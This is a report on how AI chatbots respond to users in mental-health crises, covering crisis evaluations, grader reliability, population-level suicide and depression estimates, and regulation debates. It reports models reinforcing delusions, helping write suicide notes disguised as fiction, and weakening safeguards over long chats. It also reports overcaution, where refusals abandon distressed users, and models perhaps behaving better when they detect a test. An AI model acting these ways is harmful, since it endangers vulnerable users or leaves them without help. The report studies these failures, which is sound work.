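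Therabot's results may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot used alone. A ChatGPT user may talk late into the night about anything, and nobody decides beforehand whether the chatbot suits that person's illness. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the Therabot team's warning that companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

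*The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that people in the Therabot trial's eating disorder group were at high risk but did not yet have an established disorder. The trial therefore offers little guidance on people who already have anorexia. The review also calls for larger trials with active comparison groups.

On this evidence, a chatbot can probably ease mild or moderate depression for a few weeks. There is much less reason to think that it can treat severe illness, or that a purpose-built app is better than ChatGPT for ordinary low mood.

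### How current models respond in a crisis

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model in conversations with simulated users. When the simulated users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the August 2025 version complied with OpenAI's policy in 27% of cases and the October version in 93%. In conversations about emotional reliance, compliance rose from 51% to 98%.

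OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 27% does not estimate how ChatGPT treated ordinary users. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the newer model's improvement, because a model that fails a case partly by bad luck will often pass it on a second attempt without having improved. A rise of 66 points is too large for luck to explain much of it, but another model graded the answers using rules that OpenAI wrote.

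#### Transluce's evaluation

Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published the broadest independent check on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

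Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed to be difficult. Automated judges checked each conversation with a chatbot for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours, such as encouraging suicide, have well-understood effects on people in crisis, while the effects of the other half are less clear.

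To make the simulated users realistic, Transluce needed to know how real users write. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI safety gaps* that AI companies scanned a week of their users' chats and passed on anonymised patterns, but not the chats. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied such data about ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce has published its test conversations and a template of its legal agreements with the companies, so outsiders can check how independent it was.

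The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they did more to connect users with human support. These models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

This is strong evidence of improvement, because every model faced the same set of users. The choice of model still matters a lot, since the worst of the newest models reinforced a delusion or mania in more than a third of conversations. The test also can't rule out rare behaviours. It works out at about 650 conversations per variant, and a behaviour that never occurs in 650 independent conversations could still have a true rate as high as about 0.5% in conversations like these.

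#### Fiction and farewell notes

Most of the remaining problems occur when a request looks like a practical task. Recent models will still help write a story about suicide when the details suggest the story is about the user, and they sometimes help write farewell notes to relatives. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios' *Study* (2026).

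A woman might tell a chatbot that she has lost her job at a garden centre and can't face her sister. An hour later she asks for a short story about a florist who puts her affairs in order, and then for the letter the florist leaves behind. Neither request mentions the woman herself, and a model that treats each one as a writing exercise will produce a polished suicide note.

Transluce rightly calls such creative writing a grey area. Novelists write about suicide, and so do people who survived an attempt years ago and want to describe it. A ban would prevent chatbots from helping any of them. The chatbot should probably ask the woman whether the story is about her before writing any of it, a question that would take a novelist a few seconds to answer.

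Transluce also compared the chatbot apps that most people use with the models that developers access through a programming interface. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. Transluce could test older models only through the interface because the companies had withdrawn them from their apps.

#### Recognising distress and asking about it

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes other new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. This is compatible with Transluce's results, since referrals can become more common and still be missing when someone needs one.

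Chatbots can also sound supportive without finding out what is wrong. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models with 200 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. The patients' problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse. On a scale of 0 to 100, the configurations averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring the risk, and the weakest scored 22.1. The weaker models offered sympathy but didn't ask essential questions, such as how immediate the danger was.

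Simple fixes did little for most models. Telling a model to behave like a therapist improved its handling of risk in 24 comparisons and worsened it in 37, though some weak models improved a lot. Letting models reason for longer before they replied did not improve results on average either.

### Why long conversations are harder

Conversations in Transluce's evaluation average about 20 messages, while those of people who came to harm often ran to thousands. ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). In its example, the chatbot correctly names a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

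Risk can also build up within short conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer and colleagues analysed 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, each lasting at most ten turns. Harmful behaviour tended to accumulate over several turns instead of appearing suddenly.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) set models a harder test by using real conversations. It drew 589 excerpts, typically just under 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 of the delusional users whose conversations Moore had already analysed. The researchers gave each model the log up to one of the user's messages and graded its reply. They then moved on to the user's next message in the original log, so the model's reply never changed what the user said next.

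When the researchers included 350 more messages from the preceding conversation, failures to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of this rise could come from the tested model imitating the earlier chatbot's bad replies. Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often those replies already showed the behaviour in question, and still found that each additional 100 messages made delusional replies about 4 percentage points more common and discouragement of harm about 4 points less common.

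Newer models generally did better, but improvement was not steady. Delusional replies, such as endorsing a false belief, rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% with GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. The rate was 86.2% for the original replies in the logs, but that is the wrong baseline because the researchers had picked those stretches for their harmful replies. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, did much better when it answered the same messages again.

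Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave even fewer delusional replies than GPT-5.4. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant cases, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

Nicholls and colleagues had earlier tested five models on a simulated conversation with a delusional user, in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026). According to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), they showed that the models' behaviour diverged as the conversation grew longer. A ranking based on opening replies would not have shown these differences.

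#### When a delusion surrounds the distress

Aquilina and colleagues offer a partial explanation of what goes wrong. They simulated two versions of each of 30 people. In one, the person grew more and more distressed over 16 turns, until they talked of harming themselves or others. In the other, the person expressed the same distress as part of a delusion, such as the belief that self-harm served a spiritual purpose.

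The six models recognised distress about equally well whether or not it was part of a delusion, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the person towards help when it was. This failure was associated with gradually accepting the user's premises, not with emotional warmth. For example, a chatbot that has treated a user's divine mission as real for ten turns may not treat an injury suffered for that mission as an emergency.

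GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. Anyone can build a companion app on an open model, so progress at the largest companies doesn't protect everyone.

Telling models to assess the user's distress before each reply did not solve the problem, because they had already detected the distress. Telling them to check for delusional beliefs and then work out how to respond made them less likely to confirm the delusion, but they still directed people to help less often than in the version without a delusion. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports a similar result from other simulations, where delusional language grew over long conversations unless the model received a running score of it at every turn.

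### How simulated users and automatic graders can mislead

Vowels and colleagues checked whether their simulated patients talked like real ones by comparing them with 50 conversations between real people and a therapy chatbot. The language overlapped considerably. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so it is still unknown whether the simulated suicidal patients talk like suicidal people.

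A model might also detect signs of a test and behave better than usual. Moore and colleagues worry about this because they replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat. Their tests also left out memory across conversations, which many products have.

The graders are usually language models too. K-Bench's grader, GPT-4o, matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on only 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that it was more consistent than the clinicians. That comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because a consensus contains fewer random errors than one person's rating. If an item has two possible answers and each clinician independently matches the consensus 94.4% of the time, two clinicians will agree on

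0.944² + 0.056² ≈ 0.894

of items, which is the figure observed. On these assumptions, the grader was about as good as one clinician, which is respectable but no better than that. Clinicians themselves agreed only 65.7% of the time on how severe a suicide risk was, so some questions have no firm answer key.

Grading errors matter most when failures are rare:

measured rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good replies wrongly flagged

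If a grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good replies, a model that fails 2% of the time will appear to fail 11% of the time, and one that fails 70% of the time will appear to fail 59%. Errors like these make the gap between old and new models look smaller than it is, so they can't explain the improvement that Transluce measured. But they make a low failure rate for a single model hard to trust. A grader that gives higher scores to a particular company's style would be a worse problem, because it could change the ranking of the models.

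Published tests also lose value once developers can train on them, so Vowels and colleagues keep their test conversations private. In September 2026 OpenAI instead released an open test, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Anyone can inspect its contents, which matters when a company writes a test for its own products, but competitors can also train their models on it.

None of these tests measures whether anyone feels better. Vowels and colleagues, two of whom work or worked at a digital health company, say they did not measure symptoms or whether people sought help.

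### The cost of caution

A chatbot that refuses to talk gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful replies. OpenAI's October 2025 measure had this flaw because it recorded only whether a reply broke the rules, not whether it helped. A man who finally says he wants to die, and gets a two-sentence apology and a phone number, may well conclude that he should have kept quiet.

Some newer tests take this into account. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which compares 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, treats refusals as a separate safety issue. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI designed it to cover everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Needless caution would show up in the ordinary conversations, for example if a chatbot kept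 giving a suicide line's number to a woman complaining about her divorce.

In DelusionEval, models refused in 5.4% of replies overall, but in 13.6% of replies on the conversation excerpts that Moore and colleagues chose to test whether a chatbot validates feelings about self-harm. Refusing may be right if the user has asked for a method of self-harm, but it is a poor answer to someone who has only described their feelings.

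There is little direct evidence on how people react to refusals and hotline messages. The danger is easy to state, however. Suppose a gentle chatbot gets a share a of suicidal users to contact someone who can help, and a stricter one gets a larger share b of those who go on confiding in it. If the people whom the stricter chatbot puts off get no help elsewhere, it does better overall only when the share it puts off is below

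1 − a/b

If a is 10% and b is 15%, the stricter chatbot does better as long as it drives away fewer than a third of users. The limit is higher if some of those who leave talk to a friend instead. A company could estimate all of these quantities by randomly varying the wording of its crisis messages and asking willing users a week later whom they had told. Counting the hotline messages it sent would not be enough.

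Safety and kindness conflict less than this trade-off suggests. Clinicians who treat psychosis acknowledge a patient's fear without agreeing that there is a plot, which Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy. In their simulations, chatbots failed by accepting the user's story, not by comforting the user, although their grader was much less reliable on empathy than on safety. For example, if a frightened man believes his neighbours are listening through the wall, a chatbot can tell him that the last few nights sound terrifying and ask when he last slept, without agreeing with his belief.

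## Harm across a whole population

Population-level harm is an increase in how common a bad outcome is across a population, compared with how common it would have been without chatbots. Researchers have to estimate the second figure because nobody can observe the same country without chatbots. Most of the numbers in public debate leave out this estimate.

A count of cases doesn't show how many people used chatbots or how many would have come to harm anyway. It also depends on how a case is defined. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched public databases of AI incidents for conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. In one database, their software counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries,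 one about OpenAI's statistics on suicidal users and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. In a similar database run by the OECD, the researchers found only one case for 2024 and four for 2025 after removing duplicates and general news stories.

The risk to one person can differ from the harm to a population. An extra risk of one in a million is no reason for anyone to give up ChatGPT, but across a billion users it would mean a thousand more people harmed. Conversely, a psychiatrist may be right to tell a patient with bipolar disorder to stay off chatbots at night, even if chatbots do the population no net harm.

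### OpenAI's estimates of distress

The most quoted figures describe a third thing, the share of users in distress. They come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October 2025. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), which gives these numbers of people:

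| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can appear in several rows, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. An OpenAI executive put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion on 2 November 2026, according to the research site Sacra. If the shares were still the same, 840,000 of those users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would fall into each of the other rows. But OpenAI does not appear to have updated the shares, and newer users may differ from earlier ones.

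To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, asked outside clinicians to review them, and had its system flag conversations that matched. The company calls the results initial and warns that small differences in measurement can change them a lot, partly because of false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 80% of them, or 0.04% of all users. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of the other users, the total comes to the published 0.07%, and more than two in five of the flagged users are false alarms.

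Estimating a yearly number from a weekly share also requires knowing how many people reappear from week to week. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each time.

None of these figures measures harm by ChatGPT. A far higher share of a crisis line's callers are thinking about suicide, but that doesn't mean the line made them suicidal. The estimate of 1.2 million could be accurate whether ChatGPT made all of these people worse, helped all of them or made no difference. It does show how many people in possible danger the company reaches each week, and so how much the quality of ChatGPT's replies could matter.

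Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate how often chatbots respond badly. They assumed that each week 0.15% of every chatbot's American users have a conversation about suicide or self-harm, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then applied OpenAI's rates of undesired replies, about 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of that year. On these assumptions, the number of conversations with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, even though their share fell from about 60% to 33%.

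That pattern is plausible, but the totals are probably much too high. OpenAI's rates come from deliberately difficult test conversations, not from ordinary use. The user numbers look inflated too. The method gives 243 million weekly users in the United States by December 2025, but two months later Pew found that only about half of American adults used chatbots at all. People who use several chatbots probably account for much of the excess.

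### Suicides among a billion users

ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. The World Health Organization's latest estimate of the global suicide rate is 8.9 per 100,000 people a year, for 2021, as reported in IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). If a billion users had the same rate and chatbots had no effect on it, one would expect

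1,000,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 = 89,000 suicides a year

or about 1,700 a week. The true figure depends on who the users are. Regional rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025), which would give anything from 40,000 to 115,000 deaths. Many of these people would have talked to a chatbot in their last weeks, and some would have told it about their despair, even if its replies made no difference.

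If chatbots raised their users' risk of suicide by 1%, that would add 890 deaths a year, many times the number in all the lawsuits against OpenAI, but the increase would hardly show in the statistics. About 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021, so 890 more would be a rise of 0.12%, and researchers don't know the total that precisely. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington estimates about 746,000 a year, according to Go Eastern Oregon's *A Suicide Death Occurs Every 43 Seconds Worldwide*. That is 19,000 higher, more than 20 times the number of added deaths.

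Suicide rates also change for other reasons. The global rate fell by 35% between 2000 and 2021, or about 2% a year, while the rate in the Americas rose by 17%, according to the WHO passage quoted in Human Progress' *Global suicide rate dropped significantly between 2000 and 2021*. A small harmful effect of chatbots could look like a slightly slower fall. The WHO's figures end in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show its effects.

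National figures are more recent, but a small effect would still be hard to see in them. In a country of 60 million people with 6,000 suicides a year, where half the population uses chatbots, a 1% rise among users would add 30 deaths. Chance alone typically moves a yearly total of that size up or down by about 77 (the square root of 6,000), and unemployment or a change in how coroners record deaths can move it further. A 50% rise among users would be easier to see, because it would add 1,500 deaths a year and raise the national total by 25%. National totals could therefore help to rule out an effect that large, but they could still miss hundreds of deaths around the world.

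By the same arithmetic, if chatbots lowered their users' risk by 1%, 890 fewer people would die each year, and nobody would know who they were. This is a net figure, so bad replies could still have caused some deaths.

### How much depression AI use could explain

Epidemiologists use the population attributable fraction for the share of all cases of a condition that would not have occurred without some exposure. It is

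p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

where p is the share of the population exposed, and RR, the relative risk, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else. The result has this meaning only if the exposure really causes the extra risk.

The largest survey that supplies the numbers is Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. It covered 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Of these, 10.3% used AI at least daily. At least moderate depressive symptoms affected 32.0% of daily users and 25.9% of the others, a relative risk of about 1.24. The attributable fraction is then

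0.103 × 0.24 / (1 + 0.103 × 0.24) ≈ 0.024

Even if daily AI use caused the whole difference, it would account for about 2.4% of the depression in the survey, or roughly 130 of the 5,485 people with these symptoms. Adjusting for age, income and other characteristics lowers the figure to about 2%.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI use caused the whole difference. If AI use were harmful, one would expect heavier use to do more harm. But people who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher on the 27-point depression scale than those who never used it, while people who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher. These two figures are close enough to differ by chance. The link was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24, the adults people worry about most. Only personal use was linked to more symptoms, which could mean that personal conversations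 do harm or that people who feel low turn to AI for personal reasons. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit equally well with AI use causing symptoms, symptoms leading to AI use, or neither.

*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, gives another reason for caution. How often students used generative AI was not linked to depressive symptoms after adjustment. Those who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms than others, but the link was stronger for writing help and for programming. Getting help with code is unlikely to cause more depressive symptoms than confiding in a chatbot. More likely, students who struggle with their coursework both use AI for it and feel worse.

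A small attributable fraction can also arise in very different situations. An exposure that multiplies the risk by ten for one person in a thousand accounts for 0.9% of cases, almost the same as an exposure that raises the risk by 2% for half the population. A company could respond to the first by finding and protecting a few people, but would have to change the chatbot for everybody to address the second. Researchers therefore need to estimate effects separately for vulnerable users, and adjust the formula if those users already had a higher risk.

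If a chatbot lowers the risk of depression, the relative risk (RR) is below 1, and the share of cases it prevents is p(1 − RR), where p is the share of people who use it. The result depends heavily on p, which is uncertain. Pew found that a tenth of American adults get emotional support from chatbots, whereas in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, 35.2% used AI for mental health support at least weekly. If such support lowered the risk by 5%, it would prevent 0.5% of cases using Pew's figure and 1.8% using the other. The surveys asked different questions of different age groups, so both figures could be accurate.

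### Studies over time and trials

Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence of cause than a single survey, but they rarely cover a whole population. Zhang and colleagues followed only Character.AI users, and found that how intensively people used the app at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the apparent effect of chatbots depended on the measure of loneliness.

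Trials give the best evidence of a general effect, though so far that evidence concerns loneliness more than illness. The French trial added daily AI conversations, and the American trial by Zhao and colleagues took AI away for two weeks. Both suggest that AI use makes people slightly lonelier. The American trial found no detectable effect on broader wellbeing. A quarter of its comparison group, which gave up AI for only a day, dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the comparison group less than $6, which may explain the difference. Reweighting the results to account for the dropouts gave similar answers.

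The effect on loneliness in the American trial, 0.10 standard deviations, would be barely noticeable in one person, but it could matter across a population. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 10% of people would be severely lonely without AI. If AI made everyone lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, that share would rise to nearly 12%, adding about 19 million severely lonely people for every billion. This is a rough illustration, since most of the world's users differ from Americans who are willing to give up ChatGPT for $40 a week. Still, a small shift among ordinary users could cause more total suffering than the dramatic cases, even though no individual could trace their loneliness to a chatbot.

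### Model changes, outages and bans

In a natural experiment, an event outside people's control changes what happens to some of them but not to others, much as random assignment would. Several events involving chatbots could serve as natural experiments, but no published study has used one to show a change in how common suicide, psychosis or depression is across a population. Yuan and colleagues used a similar method, comparing Replika users with similar people before and after the users joined a forum. But the users chose when to join, so it was not a natural experiment, and the study counted expressions of distress in posts rather than cases of illness.

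The most obvious candidate for such a comparison is August 2025, when ChatGPT's default model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. This spoils the comparison, because the people most attached to the old model could pay to avoid the change. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collects messages from users who felt they had lost a friend, including one who called the change "traumatic". The messages show how the loss felt to those who wrote them, but not how many users became ill or recovered.

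Outages are closer to random, since users' distress doesn't cause them. Researchers could check whether calls to crisis lines rise or fall in the hours when a chatbot is down. But most outages are too short to affect loneliness or a developing psychosis, and users can switch to another chatbot.

Character.AI's 2025 ban on open-ended chats for minors allows a cleaner comparison, because 17-year-olds lost access while 18-year-olds, who are otherwise much like them, kept it. If the ban reduced self-harm, hospital visits should have fallen among 17-year-olds relative to 18-year-olds. But JCOTS cites a Pew survey in which only 9% of teenagers used Character.AI. If the ban cut users' risk by a tenth, the rate among all 17-year-olds would fall by only 0.9%, and by less if some lied about their age or moved to another app.

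Such a ban could also do harm. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, quotes one who wrote that an app "helped me manage my mental health" but was now off limits to minors. Some users in the study wanted sensible limits for younger people and a block on sexual material, but did not want to lose all access suddenly. A researcher who counted only hospital visits would miss this teenager's loss and any improvement in friendships or sleep.

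### Two official assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a review of the science of general-purpose AI, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It found "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". It also warned that people with existing mental health problems may use AI more often than others, and that chatbots may be more likely to worsen their symptoms. The report converted OpenAI's 0.07% into about 490,000 people a week, fewer than the 560,000 above because it assumed 700 million users.

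The review appeared in February 2026, before Zhao and colleagues ran their trial. That trial and the French one now provide fair evidence that chatbot use can slightly increase loneliness on average. The review's conclusion still holds for suicide and psychosis.

In August 2026, Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, similarly found little evidence that chatbot design causes emotional harm at the population level. It recommended legislation anyway, arguing that some users had suffered extreme harm, companies had not shown enough commitment to safety, and laws could force companies to release the information researchers lack. Bengio and colleagues made no policy recommendations, but described an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

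According to JCOTS, 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, though elsewhere in the same review it counts 16 bills. Most of the proposals require companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human, refer users who show signs of suicide risk to help, report on safety and give minors extra protection.

### The argument for acting before proof

The case JCOTS makes can be set out in five premises:

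1. Chatbots have plausibly contributed to extreme harm to some users.
2. A product can need regulation even if it hasn't measurably raised the national rate of any illness.
3. Conclusive evidence will take years, partly because companies hold the data.
4. Companies won't do enough voluntarily.
5. The proposed laws would prevent more harm than they cause.

Chat logs and case reports support the claim that chatbots can cause extreme harm, although they rarely show what would have happened without the chatbot. In the logs of 19 users who reported severe harm, when users disclosed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of cases and encouraged or assisted it in almost 10%. A company should fix this even without a survey of how common it is across the population.

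The arithmetic on suicide supports the claim that regulation needn't wait for a national rise, because an effect that killed 890 people a year would not show up in the statistics. A lawmaker who required a visible rise before acting would in effect be tolerating any harm of that size. JCOTS also cites written evidence submitted to the British government, which says that documented harm to individuals has historically been enough to force changes to other unsafe products.

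JCOTS bases its claims about time and voluntary action on the history of social media. American states began passing laws aimed specifically at social media only within the last three years, and researchers still disagree about its average effect on young people's mental health. Meanwhile, companies introduced safeguards that repeatedly failed to work as promised. Much of the reliable information came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits, including a New Mexico case that ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety.

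The comparison with social media has limits. Chatbot companies have made some real improvements without a specific law, although lawsuits and bad publicity surely helped. In Transluce's tests, newer models gave much safer replies. A sceptic could also argue that years of social media research found no large average effect because there was none. A 2019 review of more than 80 reviews and studies found only a small negative link between digital technology and adolescents' wellbeing, and Perlis and colleagues cite trials in which giving up social media helped only very modestly.

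The least certain premise is that the laws would do more good than harm. JCOTS itself describes the available policies as untested. A notice that a chatbot isn't human is easy to add, but it may do little for someone who already knows this and feels attached anyway. Stricter measures could drive some people away from a source of comfort.

### The argument for waiting

Those who would rather wait can reason as follows:

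1. No study has shown that chatbots raise the rate of suicide, psychosis or any other serious illness across a population, and their net effect could be good.
2. Restrictions take away something that helps some users.
3. Chatbots change faster than laws, so early rules may lock in measures that don't work.
4. Better evidence will arrive soon enough to justify the harm that happens in the meantime.

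Evidence for a general rise in harm is lacking, but hardly any studies could detect a modest rise, so this is only a weak reason to doubt that one has happened. The concern about taking help away from users has better support. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide based on a workshop, argues that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation in a crisis may itself cause harm by abandoning the user. A rule that punishes companies for every bad reply about suicide, but never for a refusal, would encourage chatbots to cut off these conversations.

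Rules can become outdated. A law written around GPT-4o's behaviour in early 2025 might have required tests that later models pass easily while missing the disguised requests that still cause trouble. This is more a reason to write laws about outcomes and review them often, as JCOTS proposes to do after one year, than to have no laws.

Waiting makes sense only if it produces evidence, and as things stand it may not. The companies have the usage data, health services have the medical records, and no one is required to link them. After a few more years of surveys, researchers might have a more precise estimate of the association between depression and heavier chatbot use but still not know what causes it.

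Neither side can settle the matter by pointing to uncertainty, because the answer also depends on how well a given measure works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that chatbots add 890 suicides a year, and that a proposed rule would prevent half of any such deaths. The expected saving is

0.20 × 890 × 0.5 = 89 deaths a year

If the rule also caused more than 89 deaths by cutting people off from help, it would be worse than doing nothing, even with a real chance that chatbots are causing hundreds of deaths. If it didn't cut people off from help, it would be worth adopting long before anyone was sure of the harm from chatbots. Measures that have few downsides and are easy to reverse therefore need much less evidence than a ban does. The present evidence makes it reasonable to require crisis protocols and access to company data now, but a general ban for adults would need far stronger evidence.

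JCOTS suggests that companies might report how many crisis referrals they make, but that number could rise because more users are suicidal, because there are more users overall, or because the software detects more of the users who are suicidal. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that surveys and company data are needed, because these harms are so private and diffuse that incident reports will miss most of them. Comparing the 16 states that have laws with the rest won't show the laws' effects if companies make the same changes everywhere.

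JCOTS also proposes that Virginia's mental health services begin recording crises associated with digital products. These records would at least capture what happens to people outside the chat, which companies can't see. As with the Danish records, the count would depend on whether staff ask about chatbots, so they would need to ask every patient the same question, including those whose illness seems unrelated to chatbots.
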